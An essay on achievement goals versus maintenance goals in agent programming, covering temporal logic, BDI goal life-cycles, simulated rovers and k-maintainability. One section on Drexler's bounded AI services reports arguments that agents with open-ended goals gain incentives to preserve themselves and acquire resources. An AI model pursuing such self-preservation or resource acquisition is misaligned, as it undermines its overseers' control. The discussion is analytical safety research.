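# Achievement goals and maintenance goals in the tasks given to agents

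## What separates a goal to reach from a goal to keep

In artificial intelligence, an achievement goal is a goal to bring about a state once, and a maintenance goal is a goal to keep a condition true over time. "Restore the server" sets an achievement goal, and the job is over once an engineer or a program gets the server running. "Keep the server up" sets a maintenance goal. The server may already be running when the instruction arrives, and the job isn't finished even if the server is still running a year later.

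"Get the server running" and "keep the server running" concern the same condition but differ in what the agent should do once it holds. An agent given the first instruction can stop when the server is running. Under the second, a running server only means that the work is going well, and any signal to stop has to come from somewhere else, such as the company retiring the server or the contract running out.

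Researchers in several fields distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals, under various names. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, give the example of a Mars rover whose achievement goal is to perform an experiment and whose maintenance goal is to always have enough charge to drive back to base. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls the two "transient" and "invariant" goals. In automated planning, where a program works out its actions ahead of time, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, pointed out that most agents must also avoid some states and maintain some conditions on the way to a goal state. Achievement goals have still received most of the attention.

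### Agents, beliefs and plans

In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without step-by-step direction. Its beliefs are the information it holds about the world, which may be wrong or out of date. A plan is a set of steps for reaching a goal, and a trace is the sequence of states a system passes through as it runs.

Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, reviewed the types of goal then in use and proposed that a goal picks out the ways a system could unfold that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. The effort requirement matters for maintenance goals. A server in a well-built data centre may stay up for months without anyone intervening. "The server is always up" is then true of those months, but no agent need have had it as a goal.

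Much of the work on maintenance goals comes from research on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains the design using an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport. Such a system's beliefs include information about the wind, which comes only from spot readings by some aircraft. Its desires are its objectives, which can conflict, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and getting as much traffic as possible through the runway. Its intentions are the course of action it has chosen for now. These psychological terms refer to ordinary software components. A belief, for example, can be a variable or a database entry.

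Rao and Georgeff stored intentions separately because a system that reconsiders everything at every step wastes time it could spend acting. But a system that never reconsiders continues with plans that events have made obsolete, so the agent commits to an intention only until a termination condition is met.

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to specify when an agent can drop a goal. In their account, an agent has an achievement goal only for something it believes is not yet true. If it is committed to that goal, it keeps it until it believes either that the condition has come true or that it never will. An agent told to keep a server up therefore has no achievement goal while it believes the server is up. That belief would end the job of restoring the server, but it is no reason to drop the job of keeping it up.

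### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic gives these ideas an exact form. It is a notation for statements about sequences of states, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes it as widely used for expressing agents' instructions, goals and safety constraints. Three of its operators are enough here:

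- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later step.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

Suppose a shop runs an online sale and someone checks its server once an hour, six times.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: the server is up | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
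| q: the sale is over | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At step 0, □p is false because the server is down at steps 2 and 3. At step 2, ◇p is true because the server comes back at step 4. Here ◇p expresses the goal "restore the server", which is achieved at step 4. At step 0, p U q is true because the server is up at steps 0 and 1 and the sale is over by step 2, so the outage doesn't affect it. If the sale had ended at step 3 instead, p U q would be false because the server was already down at step 2.

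Van Riemsdijk and her co-authors write an achievement goal as ◇p, a maintenance goal as □p, and a maintenance goal with a time limit as p U q.

*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) explains that "p until q" requires q to occur at some point. A variant called "weak until" is also true if p holds forever and q never occurs. Weak until is a better fit for "keep the server up until I tell you otherwise", because the instruction to stop may never come.

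Working systems tend to use the time-limited form. Harland and his co-authors define a maintenance goal with four parts: a context in which it applies, the condition to maintain, a "success" condition and a failure condition. The agent maintains the condition until it believes that either the success or the failure condition holds. They warn that "success" is an odd name, because it means only that the goal's purpose has lapsed. In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) give each goal a time after which the agent should drop it. A maintenance goal can therefore have an end, but the designer has to specify it separately, because the agent can't discover it by observing what it maintains.

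The six-step trace is also a simplification because it is finite. Temporal logic traditionally assumes infinite traces, as *Time to Reason* (2026) notes, though planning and process mining often call for finite ones. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether language-model agents that use tools follow required procedures, also works with finite traces. On a finite trace, □p is true at step 4 of the table because the server is up at steps 4 and 5 and there is no step 6. This reading suits a finished log, but an operator who says "keep the server up" has no last step in mind.

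□p is also too strict. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) describes a gardener who undertakes to keep a homeowner's lawn green and an aircraft manufacturer who undertakes to keep an airline's engine in running condition. Lawns turn brown and engines wear out. When the gardener then treats the lawn or the manufacturer services the engine, everyone regards the arrangement as working. But one brown day makes "the lawn is always green" false for that period, whatever the gardener does afterwards. The paper therefore takes maintenance to mean keeping the condition from becoming false, or making it true again if it does.

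Van Riemsdijk and her co-authors offer a formula for the second half of that, □(¬p → ◇p), which means that whenever p is false, p eventually becomes true again. The server in the table satisfies it, but so would a server that is down for 29 days out of every 30, because the formula sets no deadline for the repair. An operator who says "keep the server up" means something between the two formulas, depending on how long an outage may last.

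### Constraints and schedules

A constraint that holds only while another task runs can look like a maintenance goal. For example, the constraint in "restore the server without deleting any customer data" can be written as "no data deleted" until "server up". A time-limited maintenance goal has the same logical form, so logic alone cannot separate the two. A better test is whether any work remains once the other task is removed. An agent that gives up on restoring the server can satisfy the constraint by doing nothing. An agent that keeps a server up still has work to do without any other task, because disks fill and certificates expire on their own.

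The literature does not always observe this difference. Sifakis defines invariant goals as constraints that must hold continuously, and his examples include a car that never collides and a bank account that always has a positive balance. The car has to avoid collisions while it drives to a destination, but once it is parked in a garage, it has very little left to do. If rent goes out of the account every month, however, somebody has to keep paying money in.

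In a clearer case, Wu and colleagues simulated a rover on a 20-by-20 grid with places to visit, a 40-unit battery and a charging depot in the middle. They gave the rover a maintenance goal for its battery. Each move uses one unit. When the rover has nowhere left to go and its battery condition is met, it stays put, because waiting best preserves the current state. The battery goal is therefore a constraint on travelling. It would be a maintenance goal in the full sense if the rover had heaters that drew on the battery all night.

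An achievement goal repeated on a schedule can also look like a maintenance goal. "Back up the database every night" has no natural end, but each backup is a complete job, and nothing has to be kept true between one and the next. People easily confuse schedules with maintenance because they so often use schedules to maintain things. The gardener in *Maintenance commitments* may adopt a goal to inspect the lawn weekly and treat it if necessary. If the lawn turns brown the day after an inspection, it can stay brown for six days even though every inspection happens on time. This hardly matters for grass, but six days of failure would be a disaster for a web server, even if every weekly inspection succeeded.

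(Telang and colleagues also count a mortgage as maintenance, with the borrower paying in instalments until the loan is cleared. That example seems closer to a schedule. Between due dates there is nothing about the loan that anyone needs to watch.)

### Bounded services and the problem of monitoring

The distinction bears on a proposal for building very capable AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued for picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single agent that pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself. These services are a large collection of systems that each perform tasks for a client, and one of the available tasks is building new services. The model case of a service is language translation, where the task ends when the system outputs the translated text, however much it has to know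 about the world to translate well. In a summary of the report on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that a service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

The case for safety depends on those bounds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would give a capable agent reason to preserve itself, improve its own abilities and acquire resources. Drexler replied that this applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system gains nothing by surviving past the end of the sentence, and training for efficiency would tend to remove any effort it wasted on gathering resources. Shah's summary adds that such subgoals could still appear where they help with the task before the bound is reached. That seems right, and it means that having some bound is not enough, because a limit of ten years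 leaves plenty of time for such subgoals to be useful, while a limit of one second leaves none.

"Keep the server up" has no limit unless someone adds one. The proposal has to account for goals like this, because Drexler's list of tasks for advanced AI includes "Monitoring deployed systems", alongside interpreting human requests and testing systems. A translation is finished when the whole text has been translated, but there is something to monitor for as long as a system is deployed.

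Drexler briefly addresses this, listing "monitoring service quality" among the tasks that are "bounded in scope and duration" because practical tasks must finish without undue cost or delay. He doesn't explain what bounds monitoring in particular. Elsewhere he says more carefully that essentially all practical tasks "are (or can be)" bounded, and monitoring surely belongs with those that can be. Presumably someone would divide it into separate tasks, so that one service examines the last hour's output, files a report and stops, and another does the same an hour later. Each of these tasks easily fits Shah's definition. But something has to start the next check, and notice if it never starts, for as long as the monitoring continues. It is unclear whether a series of bounded tasks can replace a standing goal, or whether the standing goal just moves to whatever starts the tasks.

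## How agent programs carry out a maintenance goal

Belief-desire-intention agents carry out maintenance as a series of repairs, each of which has an end. The program keeps the maintenance goal stored between repairs and starts a new one when the condition it is meant to maintain fails or looks likely to fail. Published designs differ in how the program detects that a repair is due and in what happens to the stored goal when a repair goes wrong.

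### Adopting, activating, suspending and dropping

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define four operations on goals. When an agent adopts a goal, it stores the goal in a suspended state with no plan attached. When it activates the goal, it either picks a plan from a library of ready-made plans or works one out from scratch, then executes it step by step. Suspending the goal halts the plan, and dropping the goal deletes the goal itself. If a plan finishes while the goal is still active, the agent makes another one.

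A type of goal is then a set of rules about which beliefs lead to which operation. In the two definitions below, the first pair of braces holds the rules the agent checks while carrying out a plan, and the second holds those it checks when it has no plan.

- Achievement goal: A(s, f) = g({⟨s ∨ f, drop⟩}, {⟨s ∨ f, drop⟩, ⟨true, activate⟩})
- Reactive maintenance goal: M(p) = g({ }, {⟨p, suspend⟩, ⟨¬p, activate⟩})

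Here s is the success condition, f is a failure condition that marks the goal as hopeless, p is the condition to maintain, ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

| | Achievement goal A(s, f) | Reactive maintenance goal M(p) |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent activates it | At once | When the agent believes p is false |
| What the agent checks during a plan | Whether s or f has come true | Nothing |
| What the agent does on success | Drops the goal | Finishes the plan, then suspends the goal |
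| What the agent does if success is impossible | Drops the goal when it believes f | Keeps making plans |

Because the braces in M(p) are empty, an agent with the maintenance goal checks p only between plans. Suppose the server comes back by itself while the agent is halfway through a repair plan that ends in a restart. The agent will finish the plan and restart a working server, whereas an agent with the achievement goal would drop both the goal and the plan.

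M(p) also has no failure condition, so if the server's hardware has burnt out, the agent keeps making repair plans for as long as it runs. M(p) has no deadline either. Work on k-maintainability adds one, since it concerns whether an agent can restore a condition within k of its own steps. A designer can add a rule for ending the goal, but these agents can drop only active goals, so an agent has to activate a dormant maintenance goal before dropping it.

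### Where the agent's beliefs come from

All of these rules test the agent's beliefs, so M(p) becomes active when the agent believes that the server is down, which may be long after the server went down. In the published rules, apart from some bookkeeping about whether a plan succeeded, beliefs change only when the agent executes a step of a plan, and a suspended goal executes no plan. An agent whose only goal is a suspended M(p) therefore cannot learn of an outage through these rules. Some other component, such as a sensor loop inside the agent or an outside monitoring program, has to check the server and write the result into the beliefs. The formalism covers the response to a failure but not its detection, which is a reasonable limit for a paper about goals, since any working agent has some form of perception.

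The gap matters most when monitoring fails. If the monitoring program crashes, the belief "server is up" can remain indefinitely, and the maintenance goal stays suspended throughout an outage. A designer could make old beliefs expire, but the outcome then depends on how the agent treats missing information. The rule for activating M(p) requires a positive belief that the server is down, so an agent with no belief either way does nothing. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, count anything absent from the agent's beliefs as false. On that reading, the agent treats an expired belief as an outage. That seems safer for something like a server, though every broken sensor then causes a false alarm.

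Later designs make perception part of the agent's cycle. In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024), Yao, Alechina and Logan describe agents that start every cycle by sensing the environment and updating their beliefs, before they look at their goals or act. The programmer still has to decide what the agent senses.

### Recovery goals and preventive goals

A purely reactive agent acts only after the condition has failed. Van Riemsdijk and her co-authors regarded prevention as the ideal, and noted that it can require an agent to refrain from doing things as well as to act. They judged that their simple rules could not easily express the reasoning this takes. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, had already distinguished the reactive agent from a proactive one, which acts when it predicts a failure. In 2010 Thangarajah, Harland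 and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, combined the two in a single construct with six parts:

- the condition to maintain
- a predictor, which estimates from the agent's beliefs whether the condition will become false
- a recovery goal, which the agent adopts if the condition is already false
- a preventive goal, which the agent adopts if the predictor expects the condition to become false
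- a success test and a failure test, either of which ends the maintenance goal.

They required the recovery goal and the preventive goal to be achievement goals, so each has its own test of success and its own end point. Only the monitoring is open-ended.

Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, worked this out in full. When the agent activates a maintenance goal, the goal enters a monitoring state, in which the agent checks the condition and the prediction but runs no plan. If either check calls for a response, the goal becomes active and the agent adopts the recovery or preventive goal. Once that succeeds, the maintenance goal goes back to monitoring. (Suspension has a different meaning here. In the 2008 scheme a healthy maintenance goal spends its life suspended. In the 2014 scheme an agent that suspends a maintenance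 goal has set it aside and stopped checking the condition.)

In one worked example, a Mars rover has to keep its battery at 10% or more. During the third step of a four-step experiment, it predicts that the charge will fall too low, so it suspends the experiment and adopts the goal of charging to 100%. When the battery is full, it drops that goal and resumes the experiment. Before it can finish, it spots a promising rock and goes to analyse it. Then dusk approaches, so it saves its partial results, aborts the experiment and drives back to base. By evening the rover has adopted and finished with several achievement goals, while the maintenance goal for the battery is still in its monitoring state.

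In the 2014 scheme, an agent that fails at a recovery or preventive goal also drops the maintenance goal. The agent drops an achievement goal when it can't find a plan for it, so a rover with no way to recharge at noon stops monitoring its battery, even if a way opens up at one o'clock. For future work, Harland and his co-authors suggested having the agent try recovery after prevention fails and drop the maintenance goal only if both fail. In one of their examples, they also assumed that emergency programming takes over if the battery goal fails.

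The 2008 agent keeps attempting a repair even when it cannot succeed, while the 2014 agent gives up after one failed repair. An operator would presumably prefer an agent that kept watching, called for help and tried again later.

### What a predictor needs to know

A maintenance goal that relies on prediction works only as well as its predictor, which the literature mostly leaves unspecified. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, which adopts this kind of goal, describes the lookahead mechanism as "provided by the agent designer".

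In a typical form of lookahead, the agent simulates each available action some number of steps into the future, discards the actions that lead to a violation, and chooses among the rest. Dastani and his co-authors cite proposals of this kind as evidence that agents can keep a condition from ever failing. Yao and his co-authors mention another such proposal, a procedure sketched by Hindriks and others with a fixed limit on how far ahead the agent looks. Some limit is unavoidable in practice because the number of possible futures grows quickly with each extra step.

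For an example of what can go wrong, suppose a rover must keep its charge at or above 20%. Each move uses 5% of a full charge, and so does each rock sample it drills. It has made six moves from its charger to a drilling site and arrived with 70%.

The drive back will use 30% of the battery, so the rover has to leave with at least 50% to reach the charger with 20%. A proactive rover that predicts this drills four samples and turns back. A reactive rover keeps drilling until the condition, a charge of at least 20%, is false. At 20% the condition is still true, so the rover drills once more, falls to 15%, and then heads for the charger. It has enough charge for three moves and stops before it gets there.

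| | Proactive rover | Reactive rover |
|---|---|---|
| Samples drilled | 4 | 11 |
| Charge when it turns back | 50% | 15% |
| Charge after three moves | 35% | 0% |
| Outcome | Reaches the charger with 20% | Stops three moves short |

Lookahead helps only if it reaches far enough. A rover that looked three actions ahead would first foresee a violation when its battery was at 30%, since three more actions would take it to 15%. The rover could still get back to the charger, but the drive would use all of the remaining 30%, so the battery would fall below 20% on the way.

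The proactive rover also relies on accurate figures. If soft sand doubles the energy used by each move on the drive back, from 5% to 10%, then 50% is enough for only five moves, and the rover stops one move short.

A simpler way to get the reactive rover home is to give it a stricter condition. If the designer sets the limit at 55%, the rover first finds the condition false at 50% and returns exactly as the proactive one does. Wu and colleagues point out that a reactive condition usually has to be more conservative, for instance by requiring enough charge to return from wherever the violation happens. However, the stricter limit also causes wasted trips, because the rover turns back at 50% even when it is one move from the charger and could safely have continued down to 25%.

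A designer who picks such a limit has in effect made the prediction in advance, for the worst case. The reactive and proactive rovers then differ mostly in when the prediction happens and how much it can take into account. Purely reactive maintenance, with no margin, suits conditions that the agent can still restore after they fail, such as a server that it can restart after a crash. It doesn't suit keeping a rover charged, because a rover with a flat battery can't drive to its charger.

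### Simulated rovers

Wu and his co-authors compared the approaches on their simulated grid, based on a rover scenario from Duff and his co-authors. They gave the rover between 1 and 15 randomly chosen places to visit and averaged the results over 100 runs.

The reactive rover from the 2006 work had to keep its battery above 20 units, half its capacity. Whenever the charge fell to that level, the rover went to the depot before doing anything else. The 2006 proactive rover only had to keep more charge than it needed to drive back to the depot from its current position. It estimated how much charge its next errand would use, and if the errand would force it to turn back halfway, it recharged first.

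All the rovers visited all their destinations, so they are compared by how much battery they used. The reactive rover used the most. It never ran out of battery because its limit of 20 units was enough to get back from anywhere, since no cell is more than about 20 moves from the depot. Keeping this worst-case margin, which the reactive rover at the drilling site lacked, meant turning back early.

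Wu and his co-authors then tested reactive and proactive versions of their own scheduler. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many random continuations of each option and picks the option that does best. Both versions used less battery than either of the 2006 rovers, and the advantage over the 2006 proactive rover widened as the number of destinations grew. Besides predicting violations, the scheduler could combine errands that shared some of the same moves. Giving a reactive rover the new scheduler therefore saved more battery than switching it to the older form of proactive maintenance. Proactive rovers still did better than reactive ones overall.

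These results provide little evidence about cases in which a late response is fatal, because no rover in them could fail. The thesis *CAMP-BDI* is more relevant. It uses a simulated logistics problem with various kinds of disruption to compare agents that look for threats to their plans and change the plans in advance with an equivalent reactive system. The anticipating agents had a significant advantage where a failed activity was likely to do lasting damage. This is consistent with the example of the rover at the drilling site, where the reactive approach fails because the violation uses up the charge needed for the repair.

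### Measuring progress on a goal that doesn't finish

An agent with several goals may benefit from measuring its progress on each, for example to decide which to finish first. This makes sense for an achievement goal, but it is unclear what would count as progress on a maintenance goal, since the condition may already hold at the start.

*Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) proposes two separate measures of a maintenance goal's progress. A maintenance goal is "permanently complete" when it is no longer relevant and the agent can stop upholding it. It is "recovery complete" when the agent has restored the condition after a violation.

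Their example is a rover that must keep its battery at 30% or more until it has explored a rock and a canyon. At the start the battery goal is 0% permanently complete. When the charge falls below 30%, the goal is 0% recovery complete, and it returns to 100% once the rover has recharged. After the rover has explored the rock, one of two tasks is done, so the goal is 50% permanently complete. Then the rover finds four targets in the canyon. It now has one task done out of five, and the figure falls to 20%. (The paper describes this as a fall in the goal's relevance, but by its own definitions relevance has risen from 50% to 80%.)

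The first measure tracks the rover's other work. It depends on how much exploring remains before the battery stops mattering, and it can go down when the rover finds more to explore. A goal to keep a server running indefinitely has no such list of tasks, so its figure would presumably stay at zero. The second measure is useful during a repair but doesn't show how near the next failure is. Rovers at 31% and 100% charge are both fully "recovery complete", although the first is about to break its condition.

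The rover needs some computer memory to recharge, so it may be unable to do so if other tasks have used all the memory. One remedy is to pause all other tasks as the first step of recharging. Another is to add a second maintenance goal of keeping enough memory free for recharging, which must also be monitored.

In their 2022 successor to this paper, Harland and colleagues noted that an agent can use resource estimates to protect a maintenance goal as well. If the agent calculates that finishing all its current errands would break the condition, it can choose a subset that wouldn't.

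### Building larger goals from the two basic types

Many practical instructions combine reaching a condition with keeping it. Dastani and his co-authors give the example of a personal assistant program that books a meeting. Getting the meeting into everyone's calendar is an achievement goal. But calendars change, so the program should also keep the participants available until the meeting takes place. In temporal logic the combined goal is ◇(m ∧ (a U t)), where m means the meeting is scheduled, a means the participants are available, t means the meeting takes place, and ∧ means "and".

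They showed how to translate goals like this into the two basic types. The agent first adopts an achievement goal to have the meeting scheduled and everyone available. When it believes it has reached that state, it replaces the achievement goal with a maintenance goal to keep everyone available until the meeting occurs. The same method covers conditions that must hold throughout, from some event onwards, between two events, or repeatedly. For example, a repeated condition could be that nobody books travel from when the budget runs out until someone approves a new one.

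The proof that the translation works rests on two strong assumptions. An achievement goal must eventually succeed, and a maintenance goal must keep its condition true without a lapse until the agent can stop. The second assumption fits the meeting example poorly. Part of the reason for wanting the combined goal was that a key participant might drop out, in which case the program should negotiate a new time. That is a lapse followed by a repair, which the assumption rules out. The framework does include a rule for lapses, but it suspends the maintenance goal when the condition fails and reactivates it when the condition holds again. M(p), by contrast, becomes active when the condition fails so that the agent can restore it.

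The proof, too, shows only that the agent will believe the participants are available until the meeting. Whether that belief is true depends, again, on whatever keeps the agent's beliefs accurate.

### Scheduling several goals at once

Recharging a battery can interfere with an agent's other work. According to Wu and his co-authors, the 2006 approach assumed that preventive measures don't interact with the agent's other intentions. Their scheduler instead interleaves recharging with the agent's other activities. In the reactive version, the recovery plan becomes available only after a violation. In the proactive version, it is always available, so the rover can recharge whenever another task takes it near the depot.

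Yao et al. (2024) go further and let a single goal combine a destination with a restriction, such as travelling to a place without exceeding a 5% gradient. They call the restriction an invariant. An invariant has no plan of its own. It rules out steps in the agent's other plans. If the agent violates an invariant that the designer has made a hard constraint, the agent drops the goal and does not try to restore the condition.

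The choice between dropping a task when a condition fails and trying to restore the condition has been traced to the Procedural Reasoning System, an early belief-desire-intention system. A 1991 version offered two ways to preserve a condition during a task. Under "passive preserve", the agent aborted the task if the condition failed. Under "active preserve", it suspended the task, tried to restore the condition, and aborted the task only if that didn't work. The 2024 scheme supports the passive kind.

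Yao and his co-authors tested it on a 21-by-21 grid with ten holes and a rover with a 50-unit battery. The rover had between 8 and 15 soil experiments to do, each worth one point. Falling into a hole or running out of charge scored minus infinity. With up to 11 experiments, the rover completed all of them in every run. With 15, it completed 14.5 on average over 50 runs. A single empty battery would have made the average score minus infinity, so the rover cannot have run out of charge in any of the reported runs. Choosing the next plan took about 50 milliseconds with 15 goals.

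The rover needed both an invariant that the battery never be empty and an achievement goal to recharge at some point. With the invariant alone, it would never have gone to the charger. It could satisfy both goals only by recharging before the battery ran out. This approach turns maintenance into a constraint plus one bounded task, and it works because the mission is finite and the experimenters chose to give the rover a single recharge. The scoring also requires the trace to end, since the agent earns its reward for an invariant only in the last state. If the experiments never ended, the rover would need a new recharging goal each time it used up a charge, and some other part of the program would have to keep issuing these goals.

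## Keeping a condition true while the world interferes

Maintenance is hardest when new damage arrives before the agent has finished repairing the old. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2008) proposes a definition of maintenance for such cases, called k-maintainability, which judges an agent by whether it would restore the condition if outside interference stopped for a while.

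### Why the usual formulas don't fit

Baral and colleagues rejected □p, "always p", as too strict for anything that needs repair. The next candidate, □◇p or "always eventually p", means that on an infinite trace p keeps coming true, however often it fails in between.

The formula □◇p is equivalent to the reactive formula □(¬p → ◇p) that van Riemsdijk and her co-authors offered. If the reactive formula holds, then ◇p is true at every step where p is false. It is also true at every step where p is true, because "eventually" includes the present step. So ◇p holds at every step, which is what □◇p means. Conversely, if ◇p holds at every step, it holds at the steps where p is false, so the reactive formula holds. Any fault in one formula is therefore also a fault in the other.

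Baral and colleagues objected that □◇p is still too strong. In their example, p means that a customer service department's inbox is empty. If customers send messages faster than anyone could answer them, the inbox never empties and □◇p is false, even though the agent works as fast as it can. In another of their examples, a cleaner can't clean a room because people are always using it, and it would be odd to blame the cleaner for that.

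□◇p is also too weak because it sets no deadline for a repair, as Baral and Eiter (2004) pointed out in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*. That is why it allows a server to stay down for 29 days out of every 30. Temporal logic can express a fixed deadline by listing the steps: p is true now, or at the next step, or at the one after that, and so on up to k. But it can't require that some deadline exist without naming it. An extension called Prompt-LTL, which *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) uses, can do this with a "prompt eventually" operator. A deadline doesn't help the agent with the flooded inbox, though, because it makes the goal stricter, and the agent may not be able to empty the inbox at all.

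These formulas don't record who did what. A trace of states shows that the inbox was full, but not whether the agent was answering messages or ignoring them. Baral and colleagues wanted to distinguish an agent that could make p true within k steps if nothing interfered from one that "really does not even try". If messages never stop flooding in, □◇p is false for both agents.

### Separating the agent's actions from the world's

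Their definitions start from a system made up of a finite set of states, a set of actions, a list of the actions possible in each state, and a transition function that gives the states each action can lead to. Some actions belong to the agent and the rest to the environment. An exogenous action is one that the environment takes and the agent can't prevent, such as a customer sending a message. Sifakis makes the same distinction between "controllable" and "uncontrollable" actions, and treats the agent and its environment as players in a game. The players in this game don't have to alternate, so the environment can act many times in a row before the agent acts.

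A control function assigns an action to each state in which the agent should act. It depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no memory of how it got there. If E is the set of states where p is true, the two central definitions are:

- Stabilizability: some control function ensures that every possible trace from the starting states visits E infinitely often and never gets stuck in a state where no action is possible.
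- k-maintainability: some control function ensures that, from every state the system can reach, the agent gets to E within k of its own steps if the environment does nothing during them.

Stabilizability, a notion from control theory, amounts to □◇p plus the requirement that the system never gets stuck. The definition of k-maintainability covers every state the system can reach, whether through the agent's actions or the environment's. If an exogenous action ruins a half-finished repair, the system is therefore still in a reachable state, and the agent needs at most k undisturbed steps from there.

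Temporal logic can express this once the states carry a label, "interfered", that is true just after an exogenous action. The requirement is then roughly:

□ within_k(p ∨ interfered)

Here within_k(x) means that x is true now or at one of the next k steps. So at every point, the agent either reaches p soon or has been interrupted.

Nakamura and colleagues stated in their 2000 paper that every stabilizable system is also maintainable. Baral and colleagues later noted an exception, in which every route back to E depends on an exogenous action. An example would be a shop shelf that only the supplier can restock. If the supplier always comes, the shelf will be full again and again, even though the shop can't fill it.

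### Two buffers

Baral and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two storage buffers that each hold up to three objects. The environment inserts objects into the first buffer whenever there is room. The agent can move an object from the first buffer to the second, move one back, or process an object in the second buffer, which removes it from the system. The goal is to keep the first buffer empty. Clearing uploaded files out of a shared folder is much the same task.

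Each of the two buffers can hold zero to three objects, so there are 16 states. A sensible control function moves an object to the second buffer if there is one to move and room for it, and otherwise processes an object if there is one.

Neither this nor any other control function can stabilize the system. Once the first buffer has something in it, the environment can wait until it is down to one object and then insert another before the agent's next step. The agent removes only one object at a time, so it never gets to zero. One endless cycle that does this has three actions:

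| Action | First buffer | Second buffer |
|---|---|---|
| (start of cycle) | 1 | 2 |
| Environment inserts an object | 2 | 2 |
| Agent moves an object | 1 | 3 |
| Agent processes an object | 1 | 2 |

The agent isn't even falling behind here. It processes exactly as many objects as arrive, but the first buffer is never empty.

Now suppose that insertions stop at the worst possible moment, with both buffers full:

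| Agent's step | Action | First buffer | Second buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Process | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Move | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Process | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Move | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Process | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Move | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | Process | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | Process | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Process | 0 | 0 |

The first buffer is empty after six steps, so the system is 6-maintainable. No control function is faster from this state, because the agent has to move three objects and process at least three to make room for them. Both buffers are empty after three more steps, so the system is 9-maintainable for the stricter goal of keeping both empty.

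The quiet time an agent needs also depends on how it acts. Suppose the buffers start with one object each and the agent always processes an object before moving another. The second buffer then never holds more than one object, and the worst reachable state has three objects in the first buffer and one in the second. Emptying both from there takes seven steps instead of nine. This agrees with tests by Baral and colleagues, in which the smallest workable k from that start was twice the capacity plus one.

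An agent can also use quiet periods shorter than k. Each insertion adds at most two steps of work, one to move the object and one to make room for it. With two undisturbed steps between insertions, the cycle in the first table can continue forever. With three, the agent reduces any backlog by at least one step each time, so it eventually empties the first buffer. With six, it empties the buffer between each insertion and the next.

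A weaker goal doesn't require such a gap. If the agent only has to keep returning to a state with at most two objects in the first buffer, the system is stabilizable. When the first buffer is full, the environment can't insert anything, and the agent needs at most two steps to bring it down to two. The capacity limit creates the quiet period, although the objects that don't fit presumably have to wait somewhere else.

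### Finding a control function

Nakamura and colleagues constructed a control function by finding a shortest path to E from each state the system might reach, then choosing the first action on that path. This method can fail even when a good control function exists.

Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach its charger. It can go across a landing, which takes two steps, or along a corridor, which takes three. On the landing, a passer-by may knock it down the stairs, and it can't climb back up. The shortest path crosses the landing, so the method goes on to look for a path from the bottom of the stairs, finds none, and reports failure. The corridor would have been fine for k = 3. (Baral and colleagues use an abstract six-state system with the same layout.)

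Their own algorithm finds a suitable control function whenever there is one. It keeps a count for each state, which is the number of steps the agent is known to need from there, and raises the counts as it learns more:

1. Set the count to zero for states in E and to one for all others. Mark a state outside E as hopeless if the agent has no action there.
2. For each action the agent could take outside E, find the worst state it might lead to and add one to that state's count. Raise the current state's count to the figure for its best action. If this is more than k, mark the state as hopeless.
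3. Mark a state as hopeless if an exogenous action could lead from it to a hopeless state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. If a starting state is hopeless, no control function will do. Otherwise the agent should take the action with the lowest figure in each state outside E.

The bottom of the stairs is hopeless for the robot from the start, and the landing becomes hopeless in step 3 because of the passer-by. The counts along the corridor are one and two, and the hall's count is three, so the robot takes the corridor.

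An exogenous action that leads to a worse but not hopeless state doesn't raise any count because, by definition, the agent gets a new allowance of k steps after each interruption.

Baral and Eiter derived the algorithm by writing the problem as logical formulas about whether the agent can reach E from a given state within a given number of steps. Every known method for solving arbitrary formulas of this kind can take exponential time. But when they rewrote the formulas in terms of what the agent cannot do, every one became a Horn clause, which is a rule with at most one conclusion. A computer can solve Horn clauses quickly by drawing conclusions until none are left. Raising a count in the algorithm corresponds to drawing one of these conclusions.

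If the input lists every state, the running time is proportional to k times the size of the input. One logic-programming version, tested on a desktop computer of the time, took 18 seconds with k = 65 for two buffers of capacity 30, which together have 961 states.

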